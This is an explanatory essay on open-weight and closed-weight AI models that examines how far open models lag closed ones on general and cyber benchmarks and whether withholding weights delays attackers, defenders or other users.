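# Open-weight and closed-weight AI models: whether restricting access slows or redirects the spread of capabilities

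## What open and closed weights are, and what developers can restrict

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers it learned in training. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and, at most, lets people use the model through an app or a programming interface. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, and so are most of OpenAI's. Meta's Llama models and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are open. Developers who keep their weights private cite the risk of misuse, though they also have a business to protect. Those who publish them cite research, privacy and wider access. A closed developer can decide who uses its model, but it is much less clear whether the people it turns away go without the capability or get something close to it from another company, perhaps in another country.

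### What holding the weights makes possible

Today's AI models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of small computing units. A weight is the strength of the connection between two units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The most computationally intensive stage alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

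Training a model produces a set of files. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Copying the model therefore costs almost nothing compared with making it.

Running a model costs more than copying its weights, because a computer has to load the weights into the memory of its chips and pass each request through them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware needed to run Llama 3.1 405B. The full model needs at least eleven Nvidia H100 chips, each of which has 80 gigabytes of memory and cost about $25,000 at the time. A version compressed to one byte per weight needs eight, so the chips alone cost $200,000 or more. A user who runs a model on their own machines, or on rented cloud machines they control, is self-hosting. With hosted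 access, the provider or a cloud company runs the model, and the user sends requests over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API), and pays by the amount of text.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model to give it a new skill or change how it behaves. It changes the weights, so anyone doing it needs either the weights or the cooperation of whoever has them. Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, about four times what the model needs to run. Methods that train only a small set of added numbers need less.

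Distillation doesn't require the original model's weights. A developer collects the outputs of a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate them. DeepSeek made small models from R1 this way, including one that runs on a personal computer. DeepSeek owned R1, but any customer who can send a closed model enough questions can collect its answers. A provider that keeps its weights secret but sells access can therefore still have its model distilled, unless it notices the customer collecting outputs and stops them.

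### From fully closed to fully open

"Open or closed" is a simplification. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, and Bengio and colleagues use a later version with seven. The table follows the seven-level version, except that the last example comes from Solaiman.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
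| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also train a custom version on the provider's machines | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study how the developer made it, within a licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
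| Fully open | The same, for any purpose | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

People often call any downloadable model "open source", but most are not. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code, and some attach conditions. Meta releases its Llama models under a restrictive licence, with code for running them but not for training them, so Bengio and colleagues classify them as open-weight rather than open-source. People still disagree about where the categories begin and end. Solaiman put BLOOM, a multilingual model, at the fully open end, but Bengio and colleagues put it one step short because its licence limits use. The G7 governments have proposed their own four-tier typology in a statement where, as the analyst firm RedMonk points out, they call the meaning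 of both terms "contested".

The distinction between API access and open weights matters most for the spread of capabilities. Someone with the weights can run the model, fine-tune it and share it, even without the training data or code. Training data and code also help in building the next model. A country or company that only downloads weights gets the model's current capabilities but still depends on someone else to publish a better one.

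### The restrictions

Withholding the weights makes a developer's other restrictions enforceable, since a developer can hardly police a model that runs on other people's machines. A licence is a weak substitute. Alibaba gave the smaller models in its Qwen2 family permissive licences and the larger ones stricter terms, but Solaiman and colleagues note that custom licences can be difficult to enforce. Sharing the weights only with selected recipients is also unreliable, because any recipient can pass them on. In 2022 Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with hosted access, but Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked 12 days later. Theft seems to be rarer. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of stolen model weights as of December 2025.

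Withholding weights also prevents users from hosting a model themselves, which some need more than they need the best model. An organisation that isn't allowed to send its records to an outside server has to use an open-weight model or go without.

Providers also restrict hosted access by country. They can block a region's internet addresses or exclude the region in their terms of service. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that companies from China and other places it had already barred kept using Claude, for instance through subsidiaries registered abroad. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore extended the ban to any company controlled by owners from an unsupported region, including through a stake of more than 50%, wherever the company operates. It said it was worried, among other things, that such customers would use distillation to improve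 their own models. The notice is good evidence that companies got round the earlier rule, but it gives no figures for how many did. To enforce an ownership rule, a provider also has to know who its customers are, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require business customers to help verify their identity and what they use the service for.

Developers of closed models can also vary what a model will do depending on who the customer is. They train their models to turn down dangerous requests and add filters that block what the training misses. Both kinds of rejection are called refusals, and they can affect legitimate requests that look like misuse. This is a serious problem in cybersecurity, because defenders testing a system for weaknesses ask many of the same questions as attackers. OpenAI addresses it with a vetting scheme called Daybreak, which has two levels of approval, Blue and Red.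 An approved organisation that switches on Red gets fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra, while Blue customers and everyone else get the standard safeguards. A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval on top of Red. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, and no customer may resell access.

So the same weights can be more useful to some users than to others. Even approved customers have requests blocked, and OpenAI's help page lists what to send to support when a "clearly defensive request" fails. Solaiman and colleagues observe that refusals and false alarms from filters can put users off a model or its provider. A defender whose honest requests keep failing has a reason to try another model, and may accept a weaker one.

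Lastly, developers can restrict fine-tuning. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027, which makes the GPT-5 example in the table dated. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice, so there is little basis for calling this a safety measure, but it affects customers who want a custom model in the same way whatever the reason. According to Tessl, a software company, these customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services, or work with open models, which don't require anyone's permission.

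### What a host controls, and what a download gives away

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, cut off a customer, investigate abuse, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. Toh and Jain argue that frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) should not be available for download. People who favour open release can accept the same list but disagree about how much these powers are worth.

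Monitoring is the simplest control. Requests to a hosted model pass through the provider's computers, so the provider can look for signs of misuse and block the account responsible. When a model runs on a user's own machine, its developer doesn't see the requests.

A host can change the model, or the filters and hidden instructions around it, for every user at once. This lets a provider repair a faulty safeguard, but it also makes some researchers distrust hosted models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which models had to tell whether a number is prime. Scores shifted by as much as 60% when OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023. A downloaded model stays as it was, which gives the user stability. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install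 it.

Developers can also withdraw a closed model. OpenAI is due to remove GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after releasing it. When OpenAI removes a base model, customers also lose the versions they fine-tuned from it. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's running list of retirements, listed fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for removal in October. OpenAI usually gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but it reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Nobody can withdraw published weights in this way. Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers post models for download, can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but people keep the copies they already have and can post them elsewhere.

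People who hold the weights can also remove a model's safeguards.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, these powers sometimes pass to other companies rather than disappearing. Meta offered no API for Llama 3.1, but other companies ran the model and sold access to it. Such companies can monitor and block their customers just as OpenAI can, but a blocked customer can switch to another host of the same model or download it.

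### Three meanings of "spread"

Saying that a capability "has spread" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Spread can mean that a second developer has a model that does what the restricted one does. Benchmark comparisons measure this kind of spread. Bengio and colleagues report one estimate that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. But the second developer's model might also be closed, or unavailable to the people who can't use the restricted one.

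The spread of a capability can also mean that a particular person or organisation can obtain it. That depends on whether the weights are public, whether any host will accept them as a customer, and what it costs. In early 2025, a user who wanted to run DeepSeek's V3 on their own premises needed about $256,000 worth of chips. DeepSeek also sold access to the same model for at most $1.10 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI charged $10 to $30 for GPT-4. For most people, cheap hosting probably did more to make V3 accessible than the downloadable weights did. The weights mattered most to those who needed privacy or control, or who expected hosts to cut them off.

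The spread of a capability can also mean that someone can use it effectively. Solaiman and colleagues stress that a released model helps nobody until they have the computing power, technical skill and tools to run it, and until it works in their language and for their kind of task. An open-weight model that matches a closed one on a benchmark may still fail at a user's task, while one that scores lower may do the task well if it is easy enough. Benchmark scores therefore only partly show whether an open-weight model is a good enough substitute for a particular user.

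Assessing a restriction means asking whether it delays the spread of a capability, for whom, and whether it changes who supplies it. A restriction can work in one respect and fail in another. It might keep a capability from amateurs for a year but from a well-funded laboratory for only a month, or it might delay nobody and move customers from an American provider to a Chinese one.

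## How far open-weight models trail closed ones, and who makes them

Estimates of how long open-weight models take to match the capabilities of closed ones range from about two to ten months. The estimates differ mainly because researchers use different tests and disagree about what counts as a match. Since mid-2024, Chinese developers have made most of the open-weight models that are first to match closed ones.

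### How to compute a lag

In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time between its release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as high. The scores come from the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis calculates by combining benchmark results. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which scored 51. The first closed model to score that high, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, came out on 5 March, so GLM-5.2 lagged by 3.4 months.

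Open-weight models wouldn't necessarily match the best closed model of June 2026 within another 3.4 months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 by then, and the calculation leaves out every level that no open-weight model has reached. It also measures the lag on the day a new open-weight model comes out, when it is shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

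Among 324 open-weight models, yaroslavvb found 23 that beat every earlier one. These 23 trailed closed models by between 2.2 months, for DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026, and 9.8 months, for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024.

The measured gap depends on the test, even for a single model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. By that comparison, GLM-5.2 was six months behind.

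### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark eventually stops being useful because all the good models score near 100%, and testers rarely run every model on every benchmark. The research organisation Epoch AI addresses both problems by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is the paper behind the index.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The formula that connects them is:

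expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a more capable model should score higher, by an amount that depends on the benchmark's slope. In Epoch AI's example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4. As a model's capability goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow one.

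Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the available scores. If models tested on two benchmarks did worse on one of them, Epoch's method rates that benchmark as harder and takes this into account when estimating the capability of a model tested only on that one. Epoch then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index suits general comparisons better than specific ones. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good at its speciality.

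In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 index points. Individual cases varied a lot. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

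For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. This time, it took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. To test significance, Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark scores and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under a stricter test that required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag was six months.

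The gap in points also suggests a lag longer than four months. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 8-point gap is almost seven months of progress. Four months is a reasonable estimate of how long it takes for the scores to become hard to tell apart, but an open-weight model that is as good as the closed one will probably take longer.

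The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind. Epoch changed its method between the two estimates, and four months is well within the October interval.

### Cyber skills and cost

The lag in the skills that matter most for misuse can differ from the lag on general indexes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the lag on these tasks at four to seven months. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

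AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, which ranged from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. The second was a set of simulated networks that a model had to break into without help. One of these, a corporate network called "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps to break into and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this network as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

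AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model can also stall in a network because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan, and the scores don't show which. The networks had no active defenders, so matching a closed model there doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

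| Pair | Closed model, cost per task | Open-weight model, cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about 1/45 as much as the model it matched. For users who run a task thousands of times, the lower price may matter more than the five-month lag. The comparison uses the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, and users who host the model themselves would face different costs.

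AISI warned that its result might not hold for the next generation of models. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill AISI had seen, and the open-weight models it tested had not matched them. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) gave the next estimate, using a version of Epoch's index built for cyber skills. The best open-weight model by then, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete working exploits. Since AISI and Epoch used different tests, the two results don't establish that the lag grew between July and October.

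A third group, Lyptus Research, measured how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus put the open-weight lag at 5.7 months. The length of tasks the best models could handle had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. These figures imply that the best open-weight model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one could. But task length also depends on how much computing a model uses. GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks when Lyptus raised its limit from two million tokens to ten million.

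### Why private tests give a longer lag

Many benchmarks publish their questions, but others keep them private so that developers can't train on them. A comparison of 17 benchmarks from spring 2026 found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones. The method was to divide each benchmark's scale into steps, usually of 5%, and count the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each step. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so the lag was 4.3 months for each step where these were the first closed and first open-weight models to pass.

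The most likely explanation for the difference is that developers of open-weight models prepare more for public tests. They may leave test questions in their training data or keep adjusting a model until its public scores improve. Either would raise a model's scores more than it improves the model's ability. Epoch also suspects this and says its own four-month estimate may therefore be too short.

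The private results also have biases, some of which would make the lag look longer than it is. Testers often run Chinese models through other hosts instead of the developers' own services to keep their questions secret, and those hosts sometimes run the models badly. OpenAI had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which may have helped closed models pass its thresholds early. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky high score.

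These problems make the lag hard to estimate, but eight to ten months is probably closer than four to six for work that doesn't resemble a well-known test. The lag on real tasks could be even longer, since large closed developers have more business customers and learn from what goes wrong for them, but no one has measured this directly. Epoch AI offers a partial check by testing whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, which few developers are likely to have trained for. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on this benchmark.

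Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. In the 17-benchmark comparison, it was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. In yaroslavvb's data, it was longest at the release of V3, less than a month before R1, and has shrunk since. AISI found that it shrank in cybersecurity. Because the direction depends so much on the tests used, there is little basis for a forecast.

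### Which developers lead

The table gives a selection of scores from Epoch's data for May 2026.

| Developer | Country | Model | Weights | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | Closed | April 2026 | 159.4 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K2.6 | Open | April 2026 | 151.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Closed | March 2026 | 149.1 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5 | Open | February 2026 | 146.6 |
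| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 146.5 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3-235B | Open | July 2025 | 145.8 |
| OpenAI | US | gpt-oss-120b | Open | August 2025 | 140.8 |
| Mistral | France | Mixtral 8x22B | Open | April 2024 | 121.2 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Falcon-40B | Open | May 2023 | 103.5 |

Chinese companies made all the open-weight models near the top, though Meta's Llama models had led the open-weight group until 2024. In the 17-benchmark comparison, counting only Chinese open-weight models made the lag much longer before July 2024 but barely changed it from then on.

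Without Chinese developers, open-weight models would have trailed closed ones by about 17 months in late May 2026 instead of six, by a rough calculation. This assumes that gpt-oss-120b would have been the best open-weight model. The first closed model to reach its score was OpenAI's o1, in December 2024. The 17-month estimate is probably too high, because Google's open-weight Gemma 4, from April 2026, had no ECI score yet, and American companies might have published more if Chinese ones had published less.

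Not all Chinese models are open. Alibaba's best-scoring model in the table is closed, as was its earlier Qwen3-Max. Mistral also releases both open and closed models. Its open-weight Mistral Large 2, whose licence barred commercial use, scored about 128 points in Epoch's October 2025 data, level with Llama 3.1 405B. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134 but was available only through an API. The Mistral and Falcon models in the table are old, so their scores don't represent what either developer could make in 2026.

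Moonshot stayed near the front for the rest of the year. In July it announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* calls the first open model of its size. It published the weights on 27 July. K3 came within three points of Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index (Cross, 2026, *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*). K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored only 46 or 47, presumably because Artificial Analysis had moved to a harder version of the index. Scores from different versions can't be compared.

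By December 2026 an American company was competing again. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Amazon's Ergo took 177 days, or nearly six months, to reach Claude Fable 5's level. Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match a closed American model that EconoTimes doesn't name. Both figures come from an index that had existed for little more than a month, so they deserve less weight than Epoch's.

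### Downloads, derivatives and usage

The best open-weight model is not necessarily the one most people use. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed download counts from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. They found that in the year to August 2025, new models from Chinese developers drew about 17% of downloads and those from American developers just under 16%. Much of the rest went to models from individuals and community groups, many of whom repackage or adapt a large company's model.

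Another measure is the number of derivatives, which are models that people make by fine-tuning or otherwise altering someone else's weights. The Stanford University policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that 63% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. Derivatives also make it harder to assign a model to one country. Stability AI's Stable Beluga 2 appears in Epoch's data as British, but the company made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2.

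OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, can measure how much each one is used. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied 100 trillion tokens of its traffic and found that open-weight models handled about a third of it by late 2025. Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13% over the year and reached nearly 30% in some weeks. DeepSeek had the most traffic of any open-weight developer, followed by Alibaba, Meta and Mistral, so Mistral was used more than its benchmark scores alone would suggest. These figures are more than a year old and predate GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

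Each measure leaves out a lot. An automated system may download the same model thousands of times, while a company that downloads it once can serve a million customers. Hugging Face doesn't count downloads from other sites. People who fine-tune a model for their own use have no reason to upload the result, so counts of derivatives miss them. OpenRouter's data exclude customers who go straight to OpenAI or DeepSeek, and anyone who runs a model on their own machines. There are no good figures for this private self-hosting, the gap that matters most for open-weight models.

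Most people also lack the hardware to host the strongest models themselves. Even compressed to one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would need at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while Llama 3.1 405B needed eight. Smaller open-weight models are more realistic for someone without a data centre. In August 2025 Epoch found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models.

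### Why a lag does not measure the effect of withholding

If OpenAI had published GPT-5.4's weights on launch day, anyone with enough hardware could have run the model then, instead of waiting 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. In that narrow sense, the lag is the delay caused by withholding the weights, though people who could buy hosted access were able to use GPT-5.4 from launch.

But the wait lasted 3.4 months because another developer took that long to build and publish a comparable model, and that time depended on computing power as well as OpenAI's decision. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so Chinese developers have had fewer or worse chips than they would otherwise have bought. Epoch roughly estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computing to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. If the chip shortage is what keeps Chinese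 developers behind, the delay depends on both withholding and chip controls. Withholding would achieve much less if those developers could build equal models at once, and chip controls would not keep capabilities from downloaders if American companies published their best weights.

Meta used about eleven times as much computing power for Llama 3.1 405B as DeepSeek used for V3, yet V3, released five months later, scored higher. DeepSeek had better methods, more recent research to draw on, or both. Still, a change in chip supply could alter the lag even if no closed developer changed its policy. In November 2026 EconoTimes reported that American limits on computing might delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027 and stretch Moonshot's "release gap" from six months to twelve or more. If that happened, the longer lag would be poor evidence that withholding weights had become more effective.

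Developers can also shorten the lag by distilling closed models they have access to and by reading published research. DeepSeek, for example, described how it trained R1, which helped other developers who wanted to build reasoning models. A closed developer that sells access and publishes papers therefore withholds less than one that keeps a model entirely to itself. The lags in this section mostly concern models on sale, so they are weak evidence of how long a completely secret model would stay unmatched.

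Secret models also distort the measured lag. Epoch can only compare models with enough public test results, and it notes that leading closed developers don't always release their best ones. If a company uses a model internally for four months before selling it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the release, the measured lag is four months but the company was ahead for eight. A developer that delays its releases can make the lag look shorter while keeping the capability from outsiders for longer.

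An average lag also hides differences in how groups outside the closed developers can get similar capabilities. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that substitutes for a withheld model can come from independent development, theft, distillation, resold access or a rival's release, and that some groups have more of these routes than others. An intelligence agency that can steal weights may not wait for an open-weight release, while a hospital's security team may have to.

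## Whom withholding delays: the arguments and a formal model

People who disagree about whether to withhold an AI model mostly disagree about who has to wait and what those people would have done with the model in the meantime.

### Time for defenders, or a delay for the wrong people

The main argument for withholding is that it gives defenders time to prepare. It is clearest in cybersecurity, where repairing a flaw takes longer than exploiting it. An attacker has to find the flaw and write code that exploits it, while a defender has to find it, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses an industry average of about 63 days for fixing a flaw in the software sector. Even a temporary delay can therefore help, because defenders who get a capable AI model a few months before attackers do can close many of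 the holes that attackers would have found with it. A developer can also reverse a decision to withhold a model, but not a decision to publish its weights.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) makes this case for giving selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on governing open-weight models, applies similar reasoning to society in general, which it says has a "narrow window" to prepare while the threats from these models are still fairly limited. Toh and Jain want more than a delay. They would give only vetted organisations access to frontier models, with a record of all use. One of their reasons is that a safety test covers only the version tested, and people who download a model can alter it and pass on untested versions.

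Critics answer that withholding delays the wrong people, because a state agency or a rich criminal group has more ways to get a substitute than a volunteer who maintains free software. Commey makes this argument most carefully, though he doesn't conclude that developers should publish. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) add that defenders can't safely depend on a few frontier providers, which control the price and can withdraw access.

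People outside security make the same complaint. An activist whose government can pressure a provider has a reason to want a model on their own computer. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* goes further and calls open-weight models the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism, which is surely too strong. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes the case for poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI models run on. Most countries can't train a frontier model, so downloading someone else's is one of the few ways to get a model they control.

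Gomes also holds that restrictions redirect demand. If people lose access and have no supervised alternative, he expects them to turn to unapproved tools and to providers outside Western regulation, with less oversight. Webster notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that cheaper Chinese models already compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Kitson reports the same worry about US government restrictions in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026). On this view, a restriction makes an American developer lose its customers and any chance to monitor them, while causing little delay.

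Gomes's evidence for this is indirect. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people get round restrictions, but neither shows a customer moving to a Chinese model after losing access to an American one. Price could also explain such a move, because a company that switches to save money would have switched without any restriction. Separating the two explanations requires cases in which access changed but the price didn't.

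### The earlier debate about publishing research

These arguments are older than the current models. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing AI research that people could misuse helps attackers or defenders more. They consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from one another, and whether attackers have the skill and resources to apply it. They ask the same about defenders, and also ask how many more people would work on a remedy after publication, whether an effective remedy exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

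The answers vary a lot between fields. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. But when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Many misuses of AI seem similarly hard to remedy. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. An AI model that finds software flaws is a more hopeful case than most, because those flaws can be patched.

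Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people for whom publication makes the most difference, because they are capable enough to use published knowledge but not to discover it. Weights matter especially to people who can't afford to train a model, so withholding weights should mainly delay those who can run a model but can't build, buy or steal one. That group includes both attackers and defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging publication only by the most capable attackers, who are the hardest to affect. A restriction may therefore be useful even if a foreign intelligence service could get round it.

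Shevlane and Dafoe's treatment of rivals is more debatable. They would have researchers set aside the common argument that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing, and ask instead what they would want the whole field to do. If every group relies on that argument, they all publish. But an American developer can't choose a policy for Moonshot or Z.ai, so a prediction of what one company's restriction will achieve has to include rival releases, as Commey does. Shevlane and Dafoe's question is better for designing an industry norm or a treaty.

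Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the comparison with other sources into a test of "marginal risk", the risk an open-weight model adds to what people can already do with closed models, web searches or older software. In six steps, an analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk without open-weight models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

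They also applied the test to two threats. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open-weight models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can fine-tune an open image model on one person's photographs, many such models run on a laptop or phone, and good defences are hard to find. The test still applies, but the cybersecurity verdict is now out of date. It dates from February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically.

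Kapoor and colleagues say the test can't settle a release decision by itself, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits and can't cover risks nobody has thought of. The test can also miss risk that builds up over many releases. If ten developers each publish a model slightly better than the last, each can truthfully say its own release added little, even though the ten together gave the public something far more dangerous than it had before.

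### Commey's model

Commey's equations deal with one part of marginal risk, the delay for each group. A laboratory already has an AI model that people could use for good or harm. Three groups might use it. Sophisticated adversaries can pursue a substitute if the laboratory turns them away. Opportunistic adversaries mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many separate organisations and software maintainers who protect systems. Commey compares four policies:

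- **Controlled access:** the laboratory keeps the weights and decides who may use the model.
- **A defender-first window:** selected defenders get access early, and the laboratory publishes the weights later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the laboratory publishes at once, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the laboratory publishes at once with few safeguards.

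Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Substitutes arrive for each group at a constant rate, λ, so a group that has waited a year is no more likely to get a substitute next week than one that has just started waiting. The average wait is 1/λ. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, such as theft, distillation and a rival's release, their rates add up, which shortens the average wait.

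To compare the groups over the long run, Commey adds up all the time each can expect to spend with the capability and gives later time less weight. The discount rate, ρ, sets how much less. At his value of 0.35, access a year from now counts for about 70% as much as access today. Someone who gets a substitute at time T and keeps it for good has discounted access of e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging over all the possible waiting times gives:

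discounted access = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

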